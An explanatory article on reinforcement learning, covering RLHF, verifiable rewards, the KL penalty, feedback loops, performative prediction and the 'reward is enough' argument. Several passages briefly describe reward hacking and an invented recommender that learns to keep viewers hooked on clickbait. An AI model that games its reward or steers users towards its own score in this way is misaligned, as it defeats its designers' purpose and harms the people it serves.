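# Reinforcement learning, general intelligence and the social questions raised by learning from reward

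## What reinforcement learning is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns what to do by acting, receiving a numerical score for what follows, and adjusting its behaviour so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Engineers have used it to build programs that play Go, control cooling in data centres and choose which notifications Facebook sends people. It is now also a main stage in training large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The designer has to know how to score the system's behaviour, but does not have to know the correct behaviour in advance. The choice of score matters a great deal because the score stands in for what people want from the system.

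Richard Bellman posed the control problem in 1957, and Andrew Barto and colleagues extended it to learning in 1983, according to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (François-Lavet, Henderson and colleagues, 2018). The field's standard textbook is Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Systems that combined reinforcement learning with neural networks achieved superhuman play on Atari video games in 2015 and mastered Go in 2016. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues trained Atari-playing agents on people's choices between pairs of behaviours. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how AI laboratories applied that technique to language models between 2019 and 2022.

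### The parts of the problem

The *agent* is the system that observes a situation, chooses actions and learns from the results. Its *environment* is everything it observes and acts on, which can include people and other agents. The word "agent" doesn't imply awareness or responsibility. Whittlestone, Arulkumaran and Crosby (2021) note in *The Societal Implications of Deep Reinforcement Learning* that it means only that the human designer is one step removed from the choice of action.

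A *state* is a description of the environment at one moment, detailed enough to predict what each action will lead to. The agent often sees only part of it. An *action* is something the agent can do in that state. The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It assigns to each state either an action or a set of probabilities over actions, and training consists of changing this rule. After each action the environment moves to a new state and the agent receives a *reward*, a number produced by the *reward function*, which may be a formula, a program, a person or another trained model.

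Lambert illustrates these terms with a thermostat. The state is the room temperature, such as 65°F, and the two actions are turning the heater on and turning it off. The reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first the policy is close to random and the temperature swings wildly. Over many trials the agent learns to heat the room when it is cold and stop when it is warm, without being told to. The agent learns from the reward how good its action was, but not which action would have been best. The reward may be zero at many steps, as in a game scored only at the end.

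Since actions have later consequences, the agent's task is to collect a high *return*, the sum of rewards over time:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. At $\gamma = 0$, only the next reward counts. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps later keeps about 35% of its value. A discount factor below 1 also keeps the sum finite when a task has no end. For example, a constant reward $r$ at every step gives a return of $r/(1-\gamma)$. When outcomes depend partly on chance, training aims to maximize the expected return, which is the average over the possible outcomes.

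Two difficulties recur throughout reinforcement learning, *exploration* and *credit assignment*. Exploration is necessary because the agent does not know at first which actions lead to reward. It has to try some whose results it cannot predict, and each trial may earn less reward than a familiar action would have. A common but crude approach is to pick a random action some small fraction of the time. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier actions led to a reward.

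### A worked example: the video app

The example below, including its numbers, is invented. Its setting is based on a hypothetical video app in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022), where an agent picks the next video and its reward is the time users spend watching.

Suppose a viewer is always in one of two states, Curious or Hooked, and the app has two actions, showing a documentary or showing clickbait. The reward is the number of minutes watched.

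| Viewer's state | Video shown | Reward (minutes) | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curious | Documentary | 6 | Curious |
| Curious | Clickbait | 4 | Hooked |
| Hooked | Clickbait | 10 | Hooked |
| Hooked | Documentary | 2 | Curious |

Clickbait is the best action for a Hooked viewer at any discount factor. It earns 10 minutes, the highest reward in the table, and leaves the viewer Hooked, so it can earn 10 again.

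The Curious viewer is the interesting case. If the app shows documentaries forever, it earns 6 minutes at every step, and the return is

$$\frac{6}{1-\gamma}.$$

If it shows clickbait forever, it earns 4 minutes once and 10 at every later step:

$$4 + \frac{10\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

Clickbait is the better choice when the second quantity exceeds the first. Multiplying both by $1-\gamma$ gives $4(1-\gamma) + 10\gamma > 6$, which simplifies to $6\gamma > 2$, or $\gamma > 1/3$. At $\gamma = 1/3$, both returns are 9 minutes. At $\gamma = 0.9$, clickbait gives $4 + 90 = 94$ minutes and documentaries give 60.

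So with the same viewer and reward, the same app should show a Curious viewer documentaries if its designer sets the discount factor at 0.2 and clickbait if the designer sets it at 0.9. The agent's actions can change the viewer in ways that affect later reward, and an agent that gives weight to later reward will make use of this, even though nobody told it to hook anyone. Because the reward counts minutes, the calculation does not include whether the viewer is better off Hooked.

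A real agent would not have the table. It would have to learn these facts by showing videos, and it would face both difficulties in doing so. The first clickbait video earns 4 minutes where a documentary would have earned 6. An agent that gave up on clickbait then would keep showing documentaries and never discover the 10-minute sessions that come one step later.

Credit assignment needs some way of passing the value of those sessions back to the action that led to them. Q-learning, which François-Lavet and colleagues present as one of the simplest and most popular algorithms, keeps an estimate of the return for every pairing of state and action. After each step it moves the estimate towards the reward just received plus $\gamma$ times the best estimate available in the next state. Take $\gamma = 0.9$, start all four estimates at zero, and for simplicity let every update go the whole way:

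- After one round of updates, the estimates for the Curious viewer are the bare rewards, 6 for a documentary and 4 for clickbait. The documentary is ahead.
- In the second round the documentary rises to $6 + 0.9 \times 6 = 11.4$. Clickbait rises to $4 + 0.9 \times 10 = 13$, because the estimate for a Hooked viewer now stands at 10. The order has flipped.
- With further rounds clickbait approaches 94 and the documentary 90.6.

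The last figure is $6 + 0.9 \times 94$, not 60, because it is the return from showing one documentary now and following the best policy afterwards.

### Language models as policies

A language model takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Drawing a token, adding it to the text and repeating these steps produces an answer. The model already has the form of a policy, because it gives a probability to each possible action (the next token) in the current state (the text so far).

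The usual set-up for chatbots is even simpler than the video app. Lambert describes it as a single step: the state is a prompt from a fixed collection, the action is the entire response, and one reward covers all of it. The response does not determine the next prompt, so there is no later state to plan for, and developers normally set the discount factor to 1. Credit assignment becomes very coarse, because a response of several thousand tokens may receive a single number. The standard method, described in *Sparsity Curse* (2026), changes the model's parameters to raise the log-probability of each sampled response in proportion to its reward, often after subtracting a baseline from the reward. If the baseline is the average reward, for example, responses that score below it become less likely. Because the reward applies to the whole response, useful and useless sentences within it become more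 or less likely together.

When a language model uses tools, it again acts over a longer sequence of steps. It can write a request to a search engine or a code interpreter, and outside software runs the request and inserts the result into the text before the model continues. Each request is an action, each result is an observation, and the environment includes whatever the tools can reach, such as files or web pages. The reward may come only after many steps. Lambert regards this as closer to classic reinforcement learning than the single-response case.

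Language models usually go through *pretraining* before reinforcement learning. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. This gives it knowledge and fluency but does not make it answer questions reliably. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", a model that has only been pretrained may continue with more questions about capitals. Developers therefore usually fine-tune it on examples of good answers before reinforcement learning starts. The *base model* of a reinforcement learning run is the model the run starts from, whether or not it has been fine-tuned in this way.

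*Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, suits qualities that no formula captures, such as whether an explanation is clear. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers then train a *reward model* on these judgements so that it tends to score preferred responses higher, and use its scores as the reward. This makes the method practical, because the trained reward model can score any number of new responses without further human judgements. OpenAI's InstructGPT, a 2022 model whose method later models followed, used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning.

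*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR, replaces the reward model with a program that checks the result. If the model is asked for the sum of all primes below 20, the checker gives a reward of 1 if the final answer is 77 and 0 otherwise, based only on that answer and not on the reasoning. For a programming task, the checker runs the code against tests. Training samples several answers to each of many questions, shifts the model towards the correct ones, and returns to the same questions repeatedly. Lambert, who worked on the 2024 project that coined the term, reports that OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 were the first models to deploy this training successfully. R1's reinforcement learning took 147,000 GPU hours, about 5% of what pretraining its underlying model took, and the share has grown since. Developers also combine the two kinds of reward, as in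 R1's last training stage, which used checkers for reasoning problems and reward models for general requests.

### The KL penalty

A run of reinforcement learning can damage what pretraining built. Under strong pressure for reward, models have drifted into repeated text, sudden changes of language and strings of special characters. The usual safeguard is to charge the model for moving away from a fixed *reference model*, normally the base model of the run. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, hence the name KL penalty. For a prompt $x$ and responses $y$, training maximises

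$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the policy in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $\beta$ sets the price. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats $\beta$ in just this way, as the price of movement, and the price is steepest for responses that the reference model considered unlikely.

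As a hypothetical example, suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets 0, and $\beta = 0.2$. If the reference model is right half the time, raising accuracy to 90% adds 0.4 to the expected reward and incurs a penalty of about 0.07, so the change is worthwhile. If the reference model is right only once in a thousand attempts, reaching 90% adds about 0.9 but incurs a penalty of nearly 1.2, which outweighs the gain.

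Lambert derives an exact solution for how far the policy should move from the reference model. The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. In the example, a correct answer gets a weight of $e^{5}$, about 148, which raises the first model's probability of answering correctly from 50% to above 99% and the second's from 0.1% to about 13%. A response with a probability of exactly zero under the reference model stays at zero, whatever its reward.

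The penalty can reduce the harm from reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose, but it does not correct the flawed reward that causes the problem. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that the penalty limits how much the policy changes but not the direction of the change. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls it a last-resort hedge, because training with a flawed reward still moves the model toward the wrong goal, only less far.

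Most RLHF still penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point, because a reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement and a policy that strays far from familiar text can exploit the reward model's errors. Many developers of reasoning models have dropped the penalty. Lambert explains that their training runs are longer and that checkers are harder to over-optimise than reward models, so there is more to gain from letting the policy move far from where it started.

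## How learning from consequences differs from learning from examples

Most machine learning is *supervised*: each training example pairs an input with the output the model should give. Pretraining works this way, with the next token of a real text as the correct output, and so does fine-tuning on good answers. Reinforcement learning supplies no correct output, yet its training rule for a language model looks almost the same. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, set the two side by side. Supervised training moves the model's parameters in the direction

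$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big],$$

and the *policy gradient*, the name for the reward-weighted update described earlier, moves them in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D},\; y\sim \pi_\theta}\Big[R(x,y)\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big].$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, $y_t$ is the response's token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is all the tokens before it. The model's parameters are $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability the model gives to $y_t$ after the prompt and the earlier tokens. The gradient symbol $\nabla_\theta$ means the direction of change in the parameters that most quickly raises the quantity after it, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average. In supervised training, the average is over a fixed collection $\mathcal{D}$ of prompts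 with answers. In the policy gradient, only the prompts come from a collection, while the model writes the responses, and $R(x,y)$ is the reward for each response.

Supervised training makes every token of somebody else's answer more likely, while the policy gradient makes every token of the model's own answer more likely in proportion to the reward.

The policy gradient follows from the aim of maximising expected reward. The derivative of $\log p$ is the derivative of $p$ divided by $p$, which gives

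$$\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(x,y) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

The right-hand side is an average over the model's own responses, so it can be estimated from a batch of samples. Lambert extends the derivation to tasks with many steps, where the environment responds to each action. The probability of a whole episode is the product of the policy's probabilities and the environment's. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the environment's terms disappear from the gradient because they do not depend on $\theta$. An engineer can therefore train a recommender without modelling why people choose what they watch.

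### What the score leaves out

An invented example shows what a learner loses when it isn't given the answer. Suppose a model must name the capital of Australia and gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.6, "Melbourne" 0.3 and "Canberra" 0.1. The table lists how strongly each kind of training raises or lowers the raw scores behind these probabilities. The policy gradient uses a reward of 1 for the correct city and 0 for any other, minus a baseline of 0.1, which is the model's average reward.

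| Answer | Supervised: the label is Canberra | Policy gradient: the model tried Sydney | Policy gradient: the model tried Canberra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | −0.60 | −0.04 | −0.54 |
| Melbourne | −0.30 | +0.03 | −0.27 |
| Canberra | +0.90 | +0.01 | +0.81 |

After the failed attempt with Sydney, the push towards Melbourne is three times as strong as the push towards Canberra. The reward shows only that Sydney was worse than average, not which city was right, so the other answers gain in proportion to how likely they already were. Only an attempt that happens to name Canberra corrects this. Averaged over many attempts, the pushes are −0.06 for Sydney, −0.03 for Melbourne and +0.09 for Canberra. These are exactly a tenth of the supervised pushes, because the model finds the right answer a tenth of the time.

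As Barto points out, a learner that receives only evaluations has to explore. A supervised learner doesn't need to explore, and it doesn't face the credit assignment problem either, because each target belongs to one position in the text.

A learner also benefits from producing its own data. In a theoretical analysis of planning tasks, *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that supervised fine-tuning can teach a model steps that merely tend to occur together in the examples. Reinforcement learning does better mainly because the model explores. With the basic policy gradient, however, diversity collapses as the model settles on a few routes that work.

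The score also carries little information. According to *LoRA Without Regret*, an article by the AI company Thinking Machines on efficient ways to fine-tune models, supervised learning provides more information as the number of tokens grows, while the policy gradient provides a roughly constant amount per attempt, which is at most one bit when scoring is pass-or-fail. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning on 5.3 million attempts, could therefore have gained at most 5.3 million bits from its rewards, or about 660 kilobytes.

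Even one bit is a ceiling that few attempts reach. Morris and colleagues put the useful information from $k$ attempts at a prompt at $k \cdot H(R)$, where $H(R)$ is the entropy of the reward, a measure of how unpredictable it is. If the model passes with probability $p$,

$$H(R) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

Each attempt gives one bit of information when the pass rate is one half, 0.47 bits when it is one in ten, and 0.011 bits when it is one in a thousand.

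A speculative essay, *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), argues that reinforcement learning works with the few bits rewards supply because those bits all concern success at the task, whereas most of what a model learns from predicting every token is irrelevant to that task. This works only if the base model already succeeds some of the time. Learning a language from scratch would take far more bits than rewards can supply.

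An experiment by Morris and colleagues fits that account. They froze a language model with about seven billion parameters, added 13 trainable ones and trained those on school maths problems. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 76% to 91%, and supervised training raised it to 83%. With 120 added parameters, the figures were 95% and 84%. Thirteen parameters cannot store much mathematics, so most of the ability must have been in the model beforehand. The paper also reports 88% for the model before this training under a different set-up, which suggests that part of the gain came from something minor, such as learning the expected answer format.

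One explanation is that repeated sampling in reinforcement learning separates the features of a response that affect reward from those that don't. A habitual opening phrase occurs as often in failures as in successes, so the updates that make it more likely and less likely cancel out. A supervised learner has only the demonstration, so it has to learn the phrase along with the reasoning.

The two rules coincide when the reward is 1 or 0, there is no baseline and the samples are fresh. The policy gradient then equals the supervised gradient on the model's own correct answers, scaled by how often it succeeds. A model learning from its own attempts can also get more than one bit of feedback per attempt. In on-policy distillation, which *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) examines, a teacher model provides a signal at every token the learner writes. Many of those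 signals repeat one another, so counting tokens overestimates how much information the learner gets.

### Three feedback loops

The gradients describe how the parameters change. Gilbert and colleagues look at the whole system in use and distinguish three feedback loops, which a video recommender can illustrate.

*Control feedback* is the policy reacting to what it observes. For example, a viewer skips two cooking videos and the app plays a football clip next. The app's parameters are the same, but the viewing history it takes as input has changed.

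In *behavioural feedback*, the reward changes the policy. Over the next few days the app records that viewers with similar histories stay for football and leave during cooking, and training makes the app more likely to show football to all of them. This loop also includes exploration, such as showing an occasional gardening video. Gilbert and colleagues point out that the loop blurs responsibility. If somebody starts watching violent extremist videos and the system learns to offer more, it is unclear who is responsible for the result.

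*Exogenous feedback*, or exo-feedback, occurs when the surrounding world changes in response to the policy. For example, video makers notice what the app promotes and turn to outrage and conspiracy theories to get attention. Some months later, the app is choosing from different videos, and what it learned about the old ones may no longer hold.

The designer partly determines which loop a change belongs to by choosing what the state includes. In the earlier example, where clickbait turned a Curious viewer into a Hooked one, the state included the viewer's condition, so the agent could account for it when planning. If the designer leaves that condition out, the viewer still changes, but the change appears to the agent as unexplained drift.

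### Cases near the boundary

An ordinary thermostat has only control feedback. It responds to the temperature many times an hour by following a rule that an engineer wrote, and experience never changes that rule. A thermostat that adjusts its own rule according to how steady it has kept the room's temperature also has behavioural feedback, which makes it a reinforcement learner. Enough of these thermostats could produce exogenous feedback too, by changing what people regard as a comfortable home or when a city uses electricity.

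A supervised recommender that its owners retrain every week is harder to classify as learning from examples or from consequences. Suppose it predicts how many minutes people will spend on each video, and the app gives the best positions to the videos with the highest predictions. People spend more time on a video when it has a good position, so this week's predictions alter the data for next week's training. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call such predictions *performative* in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A bank makes one when it judges an applicant risky and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

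In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) trace the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In the 1950s Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that at least one possible forecast would still come true after publication, provided the outcome lies within a fixed range and varies continuously with the forecast.

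Whether weekly retraining finds such a forecast is another matter. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, derives a simple rule for the watch-time case. Writing $f_t$ for the predicted minutes in week $t$,

$$f_{t+1} = \frac{q + b f_t}{1+\delta},$$

where $q$ is the watch time due to the video itself, $b$ is how strongly the prediction feeds into the outcome, and $\delta$ is a penalty on large predictions. Take $q = 6$, no penalty and a first prediction of zero. With $b = 0.5$ the predictions run 6, 9, 10.5 and settle at 12. With $b = 1.2$ they run 6, 13.2, 21.8 and grow without limit. A penalty of $\delta = 0.5$ tames the second case, and the predictions settle at 20.

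If $b$ is the same for every video, the settled predictions rank videos by quality, which is the reassuring part of Hardt's result. They may not if some videos respond more to promotion than others. With no penalty, a video with $q = 4$ and $b = 0.8$ settles at 20 minutes and ranks above a better video with $q = 6$ and $b = 0.5$, which settles at 12, even though retraining has converged and the predictions are accurate.

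Perdomo and colleagues call a model *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken such a model to an echo chamber, since nothing it encounters contradicts it. However, a stable model need not have the lowest error. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that when predictions strongly affect outcomes, a single stable model may not exist or may be computationally intractable to find.

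Perdomo and colleagues show this with a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. With numbers chosen here for illustration, suppose heads comes up with probability $0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1\theta$ and the model predicts $0.5 + \theta$. The stable model predicts a chance of heads of about 72.2%, which matches how often heads then comes up. The model with the lowest squared error predicts 75%, and heads comes up 72.5% of the time. This model overstates the chance of heads, but doing so makes the coin more biased and so easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call reducing error in this way *steering*, as opposed to learning.

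Weekly retraining fits the model to last week's data and ignores the model's effect on next week's, so it can steer people only by accident. Perdomo and colleagues observe that any such problem can be recast as reinforcement learning. In Gilbert and colleagues' formulation, the population is the state, the choice of model is the action, and accuracy on the resulting data is the reward. An agent trained on that problem would look for the 75% prediction.

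*Offline* reinforcement learning still uses rewards, but it learns from a log of past actions and results instead of running its own trials. The policy can still plan for delayed effects, but it cannot try new actions to see what happens. If the log never shows a Hooked viewer getting a documentary, any estimate of that action's value is a guess. Gilbert and colleagues expect such a system to do less reward hacking, because it can't search for loopholes, but to have more trouble with drift, because conditions may have changed since the log was recorded.

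RLHF on single replies has the opposite gap, because the model gets feedback on its behaviour but has no later state to plan for. Lambert calls this a *bandit* problem, after a gambler choosing between slot machines. Gilbert and colleagues argue that algorithms for bandit problems cannot plan manipulation over a long horizon. That argument no longer applies once a model uses tools or is rewarded over a long conversation.

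*Direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, does the same job as RLHF with neither a separate reward model nor fresh attempts. It takes a fixed set of response pairs in which people preferred $y^w$ to $y^l$, and minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^l\mid x)}\right]\right),$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ play the same roles as in the KL penalty. Training widens the gap between the preferred and the rejected response, relative to the reference model. Lambert classes DPO as off-policy, meaning that the data need not come from the current model, and says it does not estimate a policy gradient. The feedback is still a judgement of better or worse and not a correct answer, but the model never acts on anything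 it has learned during training. By the test of the loops, DPO is supervised learning. It moves back towards reinforcement learning if developers collect new pairs from the updated model and repeat.

A developer may freeze a model before release. This ends its behavioural feedback, but control feedback continues with every user. Whittlestone and colleagues thought frozen agents would suit only strictly regulated, static environments, and assumed that agents in the most consequential applications would keep learning. Chatbots fall awkwardly between the two, because a released version can stay fixed while its developer uses people's ratings of it to train the next one. Behavioural feedback then continues slowly, through the company.

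### Whether the loops are special to reinforcement learning

Gilbert and colleagues concede that these feedback loops are not unique to reinforcement learning. Supervised models, such as recommenders, also show behavioural and exogenous feedback when their owners retrain them on fresh data. But they argue that reinforcement learning builds behavioural feedback into what it optimises, so the risks enter when the designer specifies the task and not only when somebody examines the outputs. They add that companies often run supervised models as a kind of human-driven reinforcement learning, in which engineers close the feedback loop by hand.

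For the Curious viewer, a supervised recommender that predicts the minutes watched for the next video and plays the video with the highest prediction will choose the documentary. Retraining it every week does not change that choice, and the viewer stays Curious. The reinforcement learner with a discount factor of 0.9 plays clickbait instead.

But the example also shows the limits of the reply. With a discount factor of 0.2, the reinforcement learner picks the documentary too. And if the supervised model predicts minutes over the coming month, the app will end up choosing clickbait if its owners simply play whatever has the highest prediction and retrain. The difference depends on whether the quantity being maximised includes the later effects of an action. Reinforcement learning makes it easy to include them and lets the designer adjust their weight through the discount factor, but other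 methods can include them too. The reply doesn't cover exogenous feedback, because that loop lies outside what any of these systems optimises.

### Which social concerns follow from the loops

In 2021 Whittlestone and colleagues set out the concerns that wider use of reinforcement learning would raise for society, covering oversight, safety, reward design, data collection, security and misuse, and jobs. They wrote that the technology could introduce these problems or make existing ones worse. Comparing how systems learn from consequences and from examples helps to distinguish the new problems from the worsened ones.

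This difference leads most directly to the problem of safe exploration. An agent that learns by trial and error has to make a mistake to learn to avoid it, which is unacceptable if the mistake is running over a pedestrian or cutting off a hospital's electricity. A supervised learner can instead learn from records of mistakes people have already made. The problem is smaller when mistakes are harmless, such as when a language model gets a maths problem wrong and a checker gives it a zero. Simulators let robots make mistakes harmlessly too, but Whittlestone and colleagues warn that training in private simulations would give the public fewer warning signs before a system is released.

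A small error in reward design can lead to behaviour nobody expected, because the reward leaves open how the system should behave. Supervised learning can also have a badly chosen target, but its examples show what the output should look like.

Oversight involves two problems. A system controlling a building's energy may make too many small decisions for anyone to review. Any fast enough controller would raise this problem, including one with hand-written rules. The second problem comes from behavioural feedback. An agent may keep learning after people have approved it, so that the approval applies to a policy no longer in use.

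All large-scale machine learning gives an advantage to whoever gathers the most data, and Whittlestone and colleagues fear that police will end up using sensors installed to manage a city's resources. An agent that keeps learning also needs a constant stream of data about how people respond to it. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems needs much less data about people, because it relies mainly on the problems and a way to check the answers.

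The authors cite an argument that attacks are harder to spot during reinforcement learning. The agent produces its own data by exploring, so the training data shifts constantly and a poisoned observation can pass for an ordinary surprise. The risk of misuse mostly has a different source, since propagandists and hackers benefit from any capable system. But trial and error suits them particularly well, because they can score each message by whether it persuades or each attack by whether it gets past the defences.

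Automation's effect on jobs depends on what systems can do and hardly at all on how they learned to do it. Whittlestone and colleagues argued that automation forecasts overlooked reinforcement learning's progress in robotics when they treated dexterity as a lasting human advantage. But a robot that learned the same dexterity by copying people would threaten the same jobs.

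## The argument that maximising reward is enough for general intelligence

Reinforcement learning has produced programs that are extremely good at one thing, such as playing Go. Some of the field's leading researchers think it could also produce general intelligence, the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of circumstances. The best-known case for this view is *Reward is enough* (2021), by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, who all worked at the AI company DeepMind. They argued that an agent pursuing even a simple reward in a complex world would need perception, memory, language and social skills to succeed, and that an agent able to learn by trial and error could therefore acquire them.

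### Two claims about reward

People often confuse this argument with Sutton's older *reward hypothesis*, the idea that any goal or purpose can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. "Reward is enough" is instead a claim about what pursuing a reward produces.

One of Silver and colleagues' examples, a kitchen robot, shows how the reward hypothesis differs from the claim that reward is enough. If the reward hypothesis is true, someone who wants a clean kitchen can find a reward that a robot would maximise by keeping the kitchen clean. If reward is enough, a robot that pursued this reward well would learn to recognise dirty plates, remember where the pans go and persuade children to make less mess, although nobody rewarded it for any of these skills.

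Either claim could be true without the other. Perhaps some goals have no matching reward, but a robot rewarded for cleanliness would still become intelligent. Or perhaps every goal has a matching reward, but no practical learner makes much progress towards most of those goals.

The two are easy to confuse because the computer scientist John McCarthy defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that if McCarthy's definition and the reward hypothesis are both right, solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI.

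The argument that reinforcement learning is a route to general intelligence rests on three premises:

- A single number can represent the agent's goal.
- In a rich environment, an agent cannot earn a high reward without general abilities.
- A learner can acquire those abilities from a feasible amount of experience.

The argument assumes that goals can be expressed as maximising a single number, but how widely this must hold depends on the conclusion. Engineers need only one suitable reward to build one generally intelligent agent. Silver and colleagues also hope to explain all natural intelligence as the pursuit of reward, which requires that the goals of people and animals can be expressed this way too. An agent that people can direct towards whatever they want would need a suitable reward for each of those wants.

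### Whether one number can represent a goal

Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly what a goal must be like for the reward hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a set of preferences among *histories*, meaning sequences of observations and actions. Since chance plays a part, the preferences also cover lotteries, which give various histories with various probabilities. Five axioms are needed:

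- *Completeness*: of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Independence*: mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which is better. Somebody who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to the same coin flip between a banana and chocolate.
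- *Continuity*: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Temporal γ-indifference*: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on that step.

The first four are the standard axioms of rational choice, from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They guarantee a utility function $u$ that gives every history a value and every lottery the average value of its histories. The fifth axiom, which is new, turns this utility into a sum of rewards. For a step $t$ placed in front of $A$ or $B$, it amounts to

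$$u(t\cdot A) - u(t\cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\big[u(A)-u(B)\big].$$

Let $B$ be the empty history, with a value of zero, and write $r(t)$ for the value of the step $t$ alone. Then

$$u(t\cdot A) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(A).$$

Applying this at each step in turn gives the return defined earlier, except that the discount factor may differ from step to step. Bowling and colleagues also prove the converse, so a goal has a reward of this kind if and only if it satisfies all five axioms.

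The reward $r(t)$ is a *Markov* reward, meaning it depends only on the agent's latest experience. If a goal satisfies only the first four axioms, a designer can still define a reward as the gain in utility at each step, but calculating that gain may require a memory of everything that has happened.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had already found simple tasks that no Markov reward expresses. In one, the state is the agent's position on a grid, and the agent must always move in the same direction, which can be any of the four. No Markov reward makes the four policies that do this better than all others.

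A smaller task of theirs, in which the agent must choose a different action in each of two states, makes the reason clear. Here is a version of it with a robot that alternates between a red room and a blue room. Each room has a left door and a right door, and both lead to the other room. The robot should use the left door in one room and the right door in the other, and it doesn't matter which way round. Let $x_L$ and $x_R$ be the rewards for the two doors in the red room, and $y_L$ and $y_R$ those in the blue room. Starting from the red room, a policy's return is proportional to its red reward plus $\gamma$ times its blue reward, and

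$$(x_L + \gamma y_R) + (x_R + \gamma y_L) = (x_L + \gamma y_L) + (x_R + \gamma y_R).$$

The left side is the total reward from the two acceptable policies, and the right side is the total from the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies earn the maximum possible reward, the two unacceptable policies must earn the same total. Neither can earn more than the maximum, so both must earn exactly that, and the robot has no reason to avoid them.

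Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to temporal γ-indifference. If the robot took the left door in the red room, the designer prefers that it take the right door in the blue room, and if it took the right door, the designer prefers the left. Under the axiom, an earlier step can weaken a later preference but not reverse it. Giving the robot a memory of the last door it used solves the problem, because the reward can then be 1 for switching and 0 for repeating. The task therefore shows a limit on rewards that ignore the past, not on using a single number as the reward.

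Abel and colleagues also estimated how common such tasks are. They drew 200 random tasks at a time, each a set of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no suitable reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. But random tasks may not resemble the ones people want done. The paper also gives an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward whenever one exists. However, a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, so a designer who does not know where the agent will operate may be unable to write a suitable reward.

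Memory does not help with goals that break the axiom of independence, and Bowling and colleagues show that goals with a constraint can break it. Suppose a taxi company wants as much profit as possible while keeping its expected risk at 2 or below. Plan A earns 5 with a risk of 1, and plan B earns 10 with a risk of 3. The company prefers A because B exceeds the limit. Now suppose a coin flip decides whether the taxi follows the plan or stays in the garage, earning nothing at no risk. Plan A then has an expected profit of 2.5 and an expected risk of 0.5, while plan B has an expected profit of 5 and an expected risk of 1.5. Both are within the limit, so the company now prefers B.

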